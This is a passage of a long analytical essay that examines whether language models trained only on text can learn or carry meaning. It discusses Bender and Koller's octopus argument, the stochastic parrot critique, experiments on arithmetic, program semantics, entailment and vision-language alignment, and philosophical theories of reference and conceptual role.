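GPT-3 appeared in the same year as Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. The blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the bear problem from that experiment and, after some work on the prompt, got reasonable-sounding advice. This refutes any version of the argument that treats the bear problem as the decisive test. It is weaker evidence against the version Bender and Koller intended, because GPT-3's training text probably included advice about bears, whereas the octopus had never come across the subject. But they also said that the amount of text makes no difference, so they can't rely much on how little the octopus had read.

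At the conference, Koller agreed that the prediction amounts to saying that unrestricted communication will eventually expose a system that learned only from form. This is hard to refute, because however many tests a model passes, it could still fail another. Michael thinks this is partly why neither side could convince the other with evidence. Bender and Koller did make more definite claims, involving arithmetic, program code, photographs and translation.

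Bender and Koller also appealed to research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacted with them, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers picked up a new word from someone attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These studies are about what children need, and the Mandarin experiment is a good reason not to assume machines need the same. Speech sounds are a matter of form, and the infants couldn't learn even those from a recording, while language models learn a great deal of form without interacting with anyone, as Bender and Koller accept.

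### Which systems the argument covers

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. ChatGPT and its competitors fall outside that definition because of their post-training. *polly wants a better argument*, an essay attacking the stochastic parrot label, even claims that the argument applies to no major model since 2023.

The 2020 paper supports this to some extent. Bender and Koller wrote that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from reading-comprehension exercises, because these specify how pieces of text relate to each other. They also suggested training on dialogues annotated with whether the communication succeeded. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers are similar annotations, but they carry very little information, and preferring one answer to another doesn't show which objects the words refer to.

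Models trained on images paired with text come closer to supplying the link to meaning that text alone is said to lack. In May 2026, Bender conceded that such models may meet the 2020 definition, but only in an "extremely thin" way. That seems a fair description of matching pictures to captions, which leaves out most of what people do with words. The concession also shifts the question from whether a system has any access to meaning to how much it has, which is how Michael thought the question should be framed.

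### The stochastic parrot

Bender's next paper on the subject made the argument famous. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell asked whether language models could be too big. ("Stochastic" means randomly determined.) Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. Google asked them to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names, and Gebru lost her job in the dispute that followed. The dispute brought the paper far more attention than most papers get.

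The paper is mostly about concerns other than meaning. Bender's own lecture slides (2025) list them as the environmental and financial costs of large models, poorly documented training data full of dominant and harmful viewpoints, and synthetic text that reproduces oppression or misleads people. The argument about meaning supports the last of these. If fluent text makes readers imagine an author with something to tell them, and there is no such author, readers will trust the text more than they should.

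*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) relies on Bender and Koller (2020) for the claim that a language model's text has no author who means something by it. It describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has observed, based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender and Koller treated understanding as recovering what somebody else meant. The 2021 paper is also about whether the model means anything by its own text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, illustrate this with a sentence about a retiring chief executive, "She left the company in a strong position." It could mean that she was doing well or that the company was. We can ask a person who wrote the sentence which they meant, but if a model wrote it, there may be no answer, even if the model is excellent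 at working out what other people mean.

The label soon became a general insult for AI, and some people applied it to humans too. Shortly after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender's slides include the question of how anyone knows that she isn't a stochastic parrot, followed by definitions of dehumanisation.

Bender said in May 2026 that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not a hypothesis, which explains why she doesn't treat each new ability as a test of it. But a description can be inaccurate, and parts of this one can be checked. Models do use probabilities, but "haphazardly" is a poor word for a system that can keep an argument consistent over several pages. Whether models work "without any reference to meaning" depends on how meaning is defined, so that claim can be no more secure than the 2020 argument.

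In her blog post "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot", Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to AI systems, which can contain much besides a language model. This usefully corrects people who apply the phrase to every AI product, but it leaves open what to say about the model inside. Mitchell explains that a model parrots smaller spans rather than whole texts, choosing them by how probable they are as continuations. But every English sentence consists of spans that somebody has written before, if the spans are short enough. To distinguish models from people, "parrot" has to refer to how models choose and combine the spans.

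### Which readings can be tested

People who call models stochastic parrots mean several different things, and evidence can test only some of these claims. One claim is that a model just reproduces how often tokens followed one another in its training text. This is false, because the small model that solved new addition problems couldn't have got its answers from how often it had seen them. Calling a model a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state, isn't much of a criticism either. In a strict sense, the label fits any model that reads a limited stretch of text at a time, whatever the model computes, as long as the state includes everything in that stretch.

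Researchers can also test whether a model's apparent skill is a surface pattern that fails on unfamiliar problems. The same small model did fail when the numbers got longer. Other critics say that a model can't revise its beliefs because its weights stay fixed once training ends. But its answers often change to reflect new information in the prompt. A critic who replies that only a change of weights would count is now defining belief revision instead of predicting how the model will behave, and developers can change the weights with more training anyway.

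The claim that models don't reason, or have no goals, can be tested if the critic says beforehand what reasoning or having a goal would involve, but critics often don't. If no behaviour and no discovery about a model's internal workings would count as evidence of either, the claim can't be tested.

Another reading concerns responsibility. A person who asserts something can be asked to defend it and loses credibility if it turns out to be false. Some philosophers think that meaning and reasoning depend on having this kind of standing among other speakers. Greater ability alone would not give a model that standing, which depends partly on what people decide to hold the model accountable for. Lacking it might be a good reason not to let a chatbot sign a medical opinion, but it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong or that the model reached it by parroting.

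These claims all share a name, so someone who loses the argument about one can switch to another without noticing. The 2020 argument differs from them because it concerns the link between words and what they stand for. Once meaning is defined, whether that argument holds depends on what information the training data contains.

### Does the redescription fallacy answer Bender?

Defenders of language models often reply that calling them parrots is an example of the redescription fallacy, which treats a simple description of a system as a limit on what it can do. Millière and Buckner give the example of a piano, which is a set of hammers hitting strings but can still produce harmony. Similarly, a brain can be described as a set of firing neurons, but it can still understand. Critics therefore need to explain why a system that fits the simple description couldn't also understand.

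The reply that a statistical process could still produce understanding is a good answer to anyone who uses "stochastic parrot" as if the phrase were an argument. It doesn't answer Bender and Koller, whose objection is to the data rather than to statistics. They argue that the data leave out one side of the relation that the system is supposed to learn.

Millière and Buckner make a broader and stronger objection, that too many arguments about neural networks try to settle from first principles what a trained model could have learned, when researchers could examine the model and find out. This is persuasive against the prediction about the octopus, and on how much of the structure of meaning a model can recover from text. But no experiment could show that text alone distinguishes our world from the one in which people crack mangoes open with rocks, because the text in both is the same.

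## Arithmetic, code, pictures and translation as tests of the text-only argument

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper also names tasks that a system trained only on form should fail. Success at one of them counts against the text-only argument only if the system learned from form alone, which is hard to arrange.

### Three plus five

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. They reported that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". They reasoned that doing sums means interpreting language into an external world, in this case arithmetic.

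*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, appeared the same year and included ten kinds of arithmetic problem. GPT-3 was a base model, so it was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition. It got the problems in plain English, either with no help or after some solved examples in the prompt. The scores for addition, which *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints alongside the others, fell quickly as the numbers got longer:

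| Digits in each number | No solved examples | With solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% |

So the prediction about "any pure LM" failed in the year it was made, and on harder sums than the one Bender and Koller had chosen. But GPT-3 hadn't learned addition as a general rule, and it got only 21.3% on problems that combined several single-digit operations, even when given solved examples.

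Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that similar models were more accurate with numbers that were more common in the training text. More recent base models, which have had no post-training, are far more reliable on easy sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four, and they scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction.

Bender and Koller had used GPT-2's failure as evidence, so GPT-3's success should presumably count as evidence too, even though they could reply that a model can write "eight" without connecting the word to the number. A better defence is that arithmetic is an unusually easy case. On one view in the philosophy of mathematics, a number is only its place among the other numbers, and text contains those relations explicitly. No one holds that a physical object such as a coconut is only its place among other objects.

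### Programs and what they do

For a programming language, the form is the code and the meaning is what happens when the code runs. Bender and Koller imagined a system trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and argued that it could never learn to execute a program. They made an exception for unit tests, short checks that a piece of code gives the expected output, because these provide a weak kind of grounding. Even then, they said, the developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests.

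In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model from scratch on Karel, a teaching language in which programs steer a robot around a grid. They used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each from five starting grids. Each training example listed the five starting grids and their resulting grids, followed by the program. The text never showed where the robot was partway through a program or explained what any command did.

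The model then had to write programs for new sets of grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right results. It learned to imitate programs before it could write ones that worked. Halfway through training, its output was repetitive and about 10% correct. Over the next quarter of training, the programs became much more varied, but accuracy reached only 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter, when the variety hardly changed.

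Jin and Rinard also used probes on the model's internal activity while it was writing a program. The probes predicted which way the robot would be facing at that point, where it would be, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The simplest probe scored 63.2% and the most powerful 82.3%. But a powerful probe might be working out the answers itself. If the model's internal activity contained only a list of the commands so far, a probe could learn to run them.

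To check this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant. In one version "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another the changes were more thorough, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules, and trained new probes to read this from the same internal activity. A bare list of commands should be equally useful under any set of rules, but the scores dropped:

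| | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | Thoroughly scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest probe | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Most powerful probe | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The drops are statistically reliable and suggest that the model represents something about what the commands do, but they are fairly small. The probe still scores 76.1% with scrambled meanings, so much of its score must come from elsewhere. The experiment also didn't alter the model's internal activity, so it can't show that the model used the robot's position to choose the next command. Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model represents where the robot will be after commands the model hasn't written yet. The evidence for this is thin, because even the most powerful probe scored only 77.3% two commands ahead, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's state wouldn't change.

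This model had more than form to learn from, because the grids in its training text are in effect unit tests. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claim about Java code without any outputs. It does count against the other half of Bender and Koller's caveat, that a model must be equipped to interpret such examples, because this one was a standard transformer that predicted the grids and the programs as one stream of tokens. Since public code contains plenty of unit tests, the exception that Bender and Koller allowed covers most of what language models train on.

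### How much assertions can reveal

A line in a unit test that states what some code should equal is an assertion. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out what a learner could get from assertions in the best possible case. Their learner can pick any two expressions e and e′, put them in any context κ, and ask whether they have the same value there:

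ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

Afterwards it must be able to tell which expressions are equal without asking again.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a learner can use a simple method to sort every expression correctly by value. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. Given an expression, it goes down the list, queries whether each string has the same value, stops at the first match and records its position. "2+2" and "3+1" both lead to "4", so the learner classes them as equal without knowing what 4 is.

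The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context, as with a variable in a program or "she" in English. Merrill and colleagues proved that in some such cases no method can work. Their example has a hidden number M, which may be infinite, and an expression that is true in context n when n < M. The learner must determine whether the expression is always true, but it can test only finitely many contexts, the largest of which is n_q. If the expression is true in all of them, the learner can't tell whether M is infinite or is n_q + 1, which would make the expression false in the next context.

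This closely resembles Kripke's problem about "quus", and it has the same weakness as an argument against machine understanding. A person who didn't know M would also be stuck, even if they could see and touch things. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key and note that anyone who has it can run every program in the language. They add that the problem becomes easy if n has an upper limit, because the learner can keep halving the range of possible values for M. For numbers up to a billion, that takes about 30 questions. The theorem rules out learning the language without a single error in infinitely many contexts, which is more than anyone asks of a human speaker. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code.

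Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tried the easy case on real networks. They trained a model the size of a small GPT-2 on 819 million statements such as

(T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F),

each of which equates two logical formulas with the same truth value. (T stands for true, F for false, ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or".) No statement ever equated a formula with plain T or F. From the model's internal activity, a probe could tell whether two new formulas were equivalent 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for an untrained network. When Wu and colleagues changed the rules so that a symbol's value depended on its surroundings, the score fell to 79.9%.

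Even in the easy case, the probe did no better than chance unless the training text included trivial statements of the form a = a, which people don't often write.

Wu and colleagues also looked at English sentences about beliefs. Someone may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, even though both are Venus, so swapping the names can make a true sentence false. The largest GPT-2 and BERT models didn't seem to represent this effect of swapping names. The result is limited to two early models and doesn't show that the information is missing from text.

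### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. On the view that a sentence's meaning is its role in inference, a system that could always identify which sentences entail which would understand language. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about how people talk, a model that gave every sentence its exact probability would contain the information needed to identify entailments.

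In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe to be true. Then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that somebody says x and then y. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and the only sentences anyone can say are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". If he has two, the last two sentences are both true and a speaker picks each half the time. Otherwise only one sentence is true. The probability of hearing "two cats" and then "a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of hearing "two cats" twice is also 1/12, so having two cats entails having a cat. In the other direction, "a cat" and then "two cats" has a probability of 1/12, but "a cat" twice has a probability of 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, so there is no entailment. Someone who had only the probabilities, and had never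 heard of cats, could work all this out.

People don't choose true sentences at random. They prefer ones that tell the listener something new and don't take long to say, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. For speakers like this, the condition becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The idea is that if x entails y, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

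Counting sentences in a real corpus is not a practical way to get these probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that applying the test to four-word sentences would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take ten million times as many. A model would instead have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen, and Merrill and colleagues doubted that the models of 2022 could do this well enough.

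Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities predicted entailment well above chance, and models that were better at predicting text generally did better. In theory, an entailed sentence should be unlikely to come next because it adds nothing, but on the main collections of pairs, entailed sentences were more likely than others.

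The mistake seems to have been in the theory of speakers. Merrill and colleagues found that, in several kinds of real text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas their idealised speakers would produce fewer than 0.01%. People repeat themselves for emphasis and sum up what they have just said. For example, one reviewer complained angrily about a lemon in a beer, then added that it was not an orange.

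The backwards result is weaker evidence than the predicted one would have been. A sentence that follows from the previous one usually shares its subject and many of its words, and a model might assign it a high probability for that reason alone. But the test worked in the predicted direction for sentences built around "and" and "or", which is harder to explain this way. Merrill and colleagues' conclusion that models learn some aspects of meaning in order to predict text seems reasonable, with the emphasis on "some". Entailment is also a relation between sentences, so even a perfect score would not show that a model links any word to a thing.

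### Photographs and foreign languages without a dictionary

Bender and Koller's photograph example does involve things outside text. They imagined a system trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. In their account, the system could not look at a new photograph and say how many dogs in it are jumping.

The fact that current chatbots routinely answer questions like this doesn't settle the matter, because their developers train them on pictures paired with text, and Bender and Koller's test requires withholding such pairs. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) defend language models against Bender and Koller but agree that a model trained only on text can only relate text to other text. In their view, a model that also learns from images can connect the word "door" with a picture of a door.

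Their claim about photographs goes further than the principle that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. In the world where mangoes and coconuts have changed places, the text would be the same as ours but the photographs would be different. So a model could in principle learn which word goes with which fruit from text and unlabelled photographs together, if the relations among the words are similar enough to the relations among the pictures.

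In some small areas of vocabulary, models do learn relations like these from text. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained on text arrange colour words much as they are arranged in CIELAB, a map of colours based on human perception. *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, by Patel and Pavlick, covered directions as well as colours. It gave text-only models a few examples of a word such as "left" in a grid drawn with text characters, then tested related words such as "right". Small models struggled, but the largest could often extend the pattern to words it hadn't been shown. This is close to Michael's prediction that an octopus that came ashore would need only a few words explained, though the model did need those few examples.

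Matching two systems without any matched examples works best when both contain text. Researchers have built translation programs without any translated sentences by lining up the word vectors of one language with those of another, since the two sets often have nearly the same shape. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) did something similar for whole passages. An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a text, and different models assign vectors that look unrelated. The paper's method, vec2vec, learned to convert one model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing two embeddings of the same text. In two of the published comparisons, the correct vector was the closest match to the converted one 99% and 95% of the time. Without conversion, the correct vector was almost never the closest match and ranked around 4,100th on average. But the models on both sides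 had learned from text, so converting between their embeddings doesn't connect words with anything outside text.

The hope that pictures will fit the same scheme comes from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation as they improve, because the data come from the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues measured whether two models place the same items close together. If a vision model treats two photographs as similar, for example, a language model should treat their captions as similar. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that more capable language models agree better with larger vision models, even though the two kinds of model share no training data. But the measurement uses captions that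 people have already matched to the photographs, so while it shows that the two arrangements are similar, it doesn't show that a system could find the matches itself.

It isn't clear how close the resemblance is. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence concerns broad similarities and that the agreement weakens on fine distinctions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that newer language models continue the upward trend as long as the captions are clean and informative. Even so, a language model and a vision model agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

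Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they report that no linear transformation lines up existing image and text representations. They trace this to the data, so they don't expect larger models to fix it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, which is a linear transformation. The two papers may be comparing different things, since the second makes its comparison in what it calls Jacobian-space.

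*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, for one family of training methods, separately trained models will learn the same representation up to a rotation if their data depict the same states of the same world. Captions meet that condition poorly because they leave out most of what a photograph shows. The training method also matters, since a text model with 109 million weights, trained by one of these methods, agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. Text may therefore contain more information about how the world looks than models learn by predicting the next token.

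In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tried to match categories of images with words without using any captions. They succeeded for many sets of categories, though they also developed a way to pick out sets that were likely to work. Their result makes Bender and Koller's claim about photographs doubtful in principle. But matching categories is still far from counting jumping dogs, and text and pictures correspond least on fine distinctions, such as telling a mango from a coconut.

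## Theories on which a model's words refer or have meaning

Matching words to photographs tests what a model can learn. But a word can refer to something even if the person using it knows almost nothing about that thing, so a model's words might refer to things even if the model hasn't learned what those things are. If a chatbot writes "Paris is the capital of France", whether "Paris" refers to Paris depends on what makes any word refer to anything, and philosophers disagree about that. Language-processing researchers are divided too. About half of those in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

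### Inheriting a word's reference

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends more on its history than on what the speaker knows. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody names a thing, others learn the name from them, and later uses refer to that thing because a chain of uses leads back to it.

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to language models. In one example, a student called Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, though it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. When Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he says something false about Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the same words, the trail would not be about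 anyone. Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

A language model also gets its words from people. The name "Paris" in its training text goes back to people who lived in the city or visited it, so the model's use of the name may still refer to Paris even though the model has never experienced the city. If the model wrote "Paris is the capital of Italy", it would be saying something false about Paris, as Luke did about Peano.

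This affects what follows from the imaginary world in which mangoes and coconuts, and the words for them, have swapped places. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, a planet is just like ours except that the liquid people call "water" is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about water but were talking about different liquids. Similarly, a model trained on our text would refer to coconuts with the word "coconut", while an identical model trained in the other world would refer to mangoes with it. Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a model's words might refer to things, so Bender and Koller could still be right that a model can't learn the relation between words and things.

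Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They see some reason to think it does, because chatbots converse in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have shown that models' words refer. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned to exchange sensible messages through a screen that responds to his brain. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy's word "Peano" refers to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference doesn't require sensory contact with the world, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is human and, when he writes "Get me out of here!", presumably wants to get out.

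On this theory, if we learned that the words had a different history, we would have to change our conclusion about whether they refer. Suppose someone trained a model on random characters and, by chance, ended up with the same weights as an ordinary model. Its word "Paris" would refer to nothing, although no test of the models' answers or internal activity could distinguish the two.

### Whether the speaker has to intend it

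Kripke added the condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, which models may not do. A person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

The intention can't be to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen think the most plausible requirement is an implicit intention to go along with how other people use the word. Young children can have this intention without any idea of what a community of speakers is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models can have it too.

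Millière and Buckner describe two arguments that a model can pass on a name's reference without the intention. Koch argues that the intention's purpose is to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and that a model built to reproduce the patterns in its training text does this by design. Pepp drops the requirement, pointing out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference. The aardvark example doesn't refute either argument, because it shows that an intention can break the chain, not that continuing the chain requires one.

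In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have them. They support the first claim mainly with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone with her can see that it is sports equipment, so they naturally interpret her as saying something true. But most people considering the example would judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention helped determine what "bat" meant. Names can be ambiguous too, since "Paris" is also the name of a town in Texas and of a Trojan prince. More generally, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any string of characters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker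 has to settle which one.

They don't require these intentions to be conscious. On their account, a speaker's implicit beliefs about words consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary with them, and an implicit intention is the role such a unit plays in causing what the speaker says. They give several reasons for thinking that models have nothing like this. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means the animal or the equipment. This is true only at the start of the computation, because a transformer's later layers use the surrounding text to separate the two senses. Another is that the same kind of network can process amino acids or brain scans, so nothing about its vectors marks them as language. But neurons process sight and balance as well as language, and nobody concludes from this that brains can't mean anything.

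Under Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, evidence could also settle whether a model's words have meaning. Anthropic found activity for Texas inside Claude, and replacing it changed Claude's answer, so it looks like an internal unit that corresponds to something and helps cause what the model writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that it corresponds only to the word "Texas" and the words that appear near it in text, not to the state. If someone showed that such units correspond to places and not just to words, models would meet their standard for meaning.

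Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that chatbots are useful. They say that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent English speaker had written it. This is often worth doing, because a reader who takes the chatbot's "Paris" to refer to the French city will end up with a true belief. On this view, the belief gets its content from the reader, even though the reader would not have formed it without the chatbot.

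### Meaning at second hand

A photocopied page from a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this kind of meaning derivative because it depends on what the biographer meant. They use it to defend the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are cultural technologies. Like libraries and printing presses, the models pass on what people have written without having beliefs or purposes of their own.

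Sentences that nobody has written before are a harder case than "Paris is the capital of France", which the training text probably contains many times. Suppose a program copied single words at random from books and happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The words would have meanings, but Lederman and Mahowald would regard the whole sentence as a fluke, like the ants' trail. They contrast this with a program that replaces the name in a sentence somebody wrote. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program has preserved the structure of the original sentence.

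Preserving grammar isn't always enough to preserve meaning, since replacing other words in the same way can produce nonsense such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence inherits meaning if the process that produced it is sensitive to whether the source text is intelligible. A rough test, which they think language models pass, is whether the process produces intelligible text when it learns from intelligible text and gibberish when it learns from gibberish.

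Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that usually accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but has very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights as one trained on ours. But the example is supposed to vary intelligibility, and the community's writing would be as intelligible to its members as English is to us. A photocopier would also produce the same marks in both communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning.

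A better objection to comparing a model's output to a photocopy is that a photocopy keeps its meaning because the copier leaves the text nearly unchanged. A book copied carelessly enough would no longer preserve what its author meant. A language model changes its sources far more than a careless copyist does, so Lederman and Mahowald have to rely on "intelligibility", which they leave mostly undefined, to explain why its output still has meaning. They would judge new sentences differently if a model mostly wrote nonsense and produced a sensible sentence only occasionally, by luck.

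Lederman and Mahowald also raise a problem for their own defence. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text. In a purer version of the problem, a model would draw a new picture out of text characters, name its parts and then describe the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald expected models to manage this, but they didn't run the test.

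The reference might come from other people involved, such as those who rated the model's answers, its developers, the user who wrote the prompt or the reader. Lederman and Mahowald doubt all of these. They expect that a model without human ratings could do the same task, and they note that developers could build the same model for a purpose unrelated to conversation. A random generator, rather than a user, could have produced the prompt. The reader is the most promising candidate, but a reader could understand words formed in sand by the wind just as well.

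It would be simpler to say that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should treat invented names as some evidence that models have intentions. Their argument gives someone who is sure that interpretationism is false no reason to change their mind.

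Researchers may be able to test more directly whether the name refers to anyone. One of GPT-4's clues fits Robespierre badly, because the best-known pamphlet on behalf of the French commoners was by the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived him by four decades. If a person had set the puzzle, the right answer would be whoever they had in mind. Researchers could look for something similar in a model by checking whether activity corresponding to Robespierre is present before it writes the clues, and whether replacing that activity changes them. If they found nothing, the model might just have strung together plausible facts about the French Revolution, and there would be little reason to think that the name referred to anyone. Millière and Buckner report Pepp's suggestion that new names might depend on a basic ability to have a particular object in mind, which falls short of having beliefs about it.

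### Meaning as a place in a network

The theories so far all make meaning depend on a link between words and things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think this link is often unimportant. "Justice" has no obvious referent and "perpetual motion machine" can't have one, but both are meaningful. Even for an ordinary object such as a postage stamp, the physical details matter little. Stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and people would still call them stamps if you paid for one and attached it to something to have it delivered. On this account, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" consists largely of the concept's connections to others, such as payment, letters and delivery.

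To have the concept of a capital, then, a model needs to connect it correctly with countries, cities and governments. From "Paris is the capital of France" it should be able to infer that Lyon isn't the capital, and that someone visiting the French capital is in Paris. Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach these connections because the people who wrote it used the same connections. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs.

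One objection is that if a word's meaning depends on all its connections, any new fact about Paris changes the meaning of "Paris" and of every word connected with it. No two people, or two versions of a chatbot, would mean the same thing by "Paris". Piantadosi and Hill prefer to say that meanings grow richer. People meant something by "water" before they knew it was H₂O, and the discovery added to that concept. To make this precise, they would need a way to measure how similar two networks of concepts are. But people also differ in what they know about Paris and can still talk about it, so the problem is not specific to models.

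Conceptual role theory less easily explains what makes a sentence true. A fantasy novel might describe a kingdom, its capital and its neighbours in consistent detail. The capital's name would have many connections to other words, but no real city would make the sentences about it true. Twin Earth raises a similar difficulty, since "water" could have the same connections to other words on both planets but refer to a different liquid on each. Piantadosi and Hill respond that reference is one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. It clearly matters for "Paris", so their theory seems to imply that a model trained only on text has much of the meaning of "capital" but lacks part of the meaning of "Paris".

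A word like "and" should be the best case for the theory, because it doesn't refer to anything. Two rules seem to give it its meaning: from A and B, infer "A and B", and from "A and B", infer either one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical switch whose output is on only when both inputs are on has the same structure but doesn't mean "and". They say the rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B express something that can be true or false, and that a model's sentences don't. But they base that last claim on the earlier argument about intentions, so the switch example adds little to their case.

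Ned Block, who developed an influential version of conceptual role theory, required the network of conceptual roles to connect with what a system senses and does. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't sense or act in any straightforward way. A model that takes in images and operates other software comes closer to meeting Block's requirement.

On conceptual role theory, whether a model's words have meaning depends on how its concepts fit together. If a chatbot wrote that Paris is the capital of France but denied that a visitor to the French capital was in Paris, it would lack part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can determine what a model means from its training data or design alone. On the causal theory, meaning depends mostly on the history of the training data and very little on how the model organises its concepts.

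### What internal states are for

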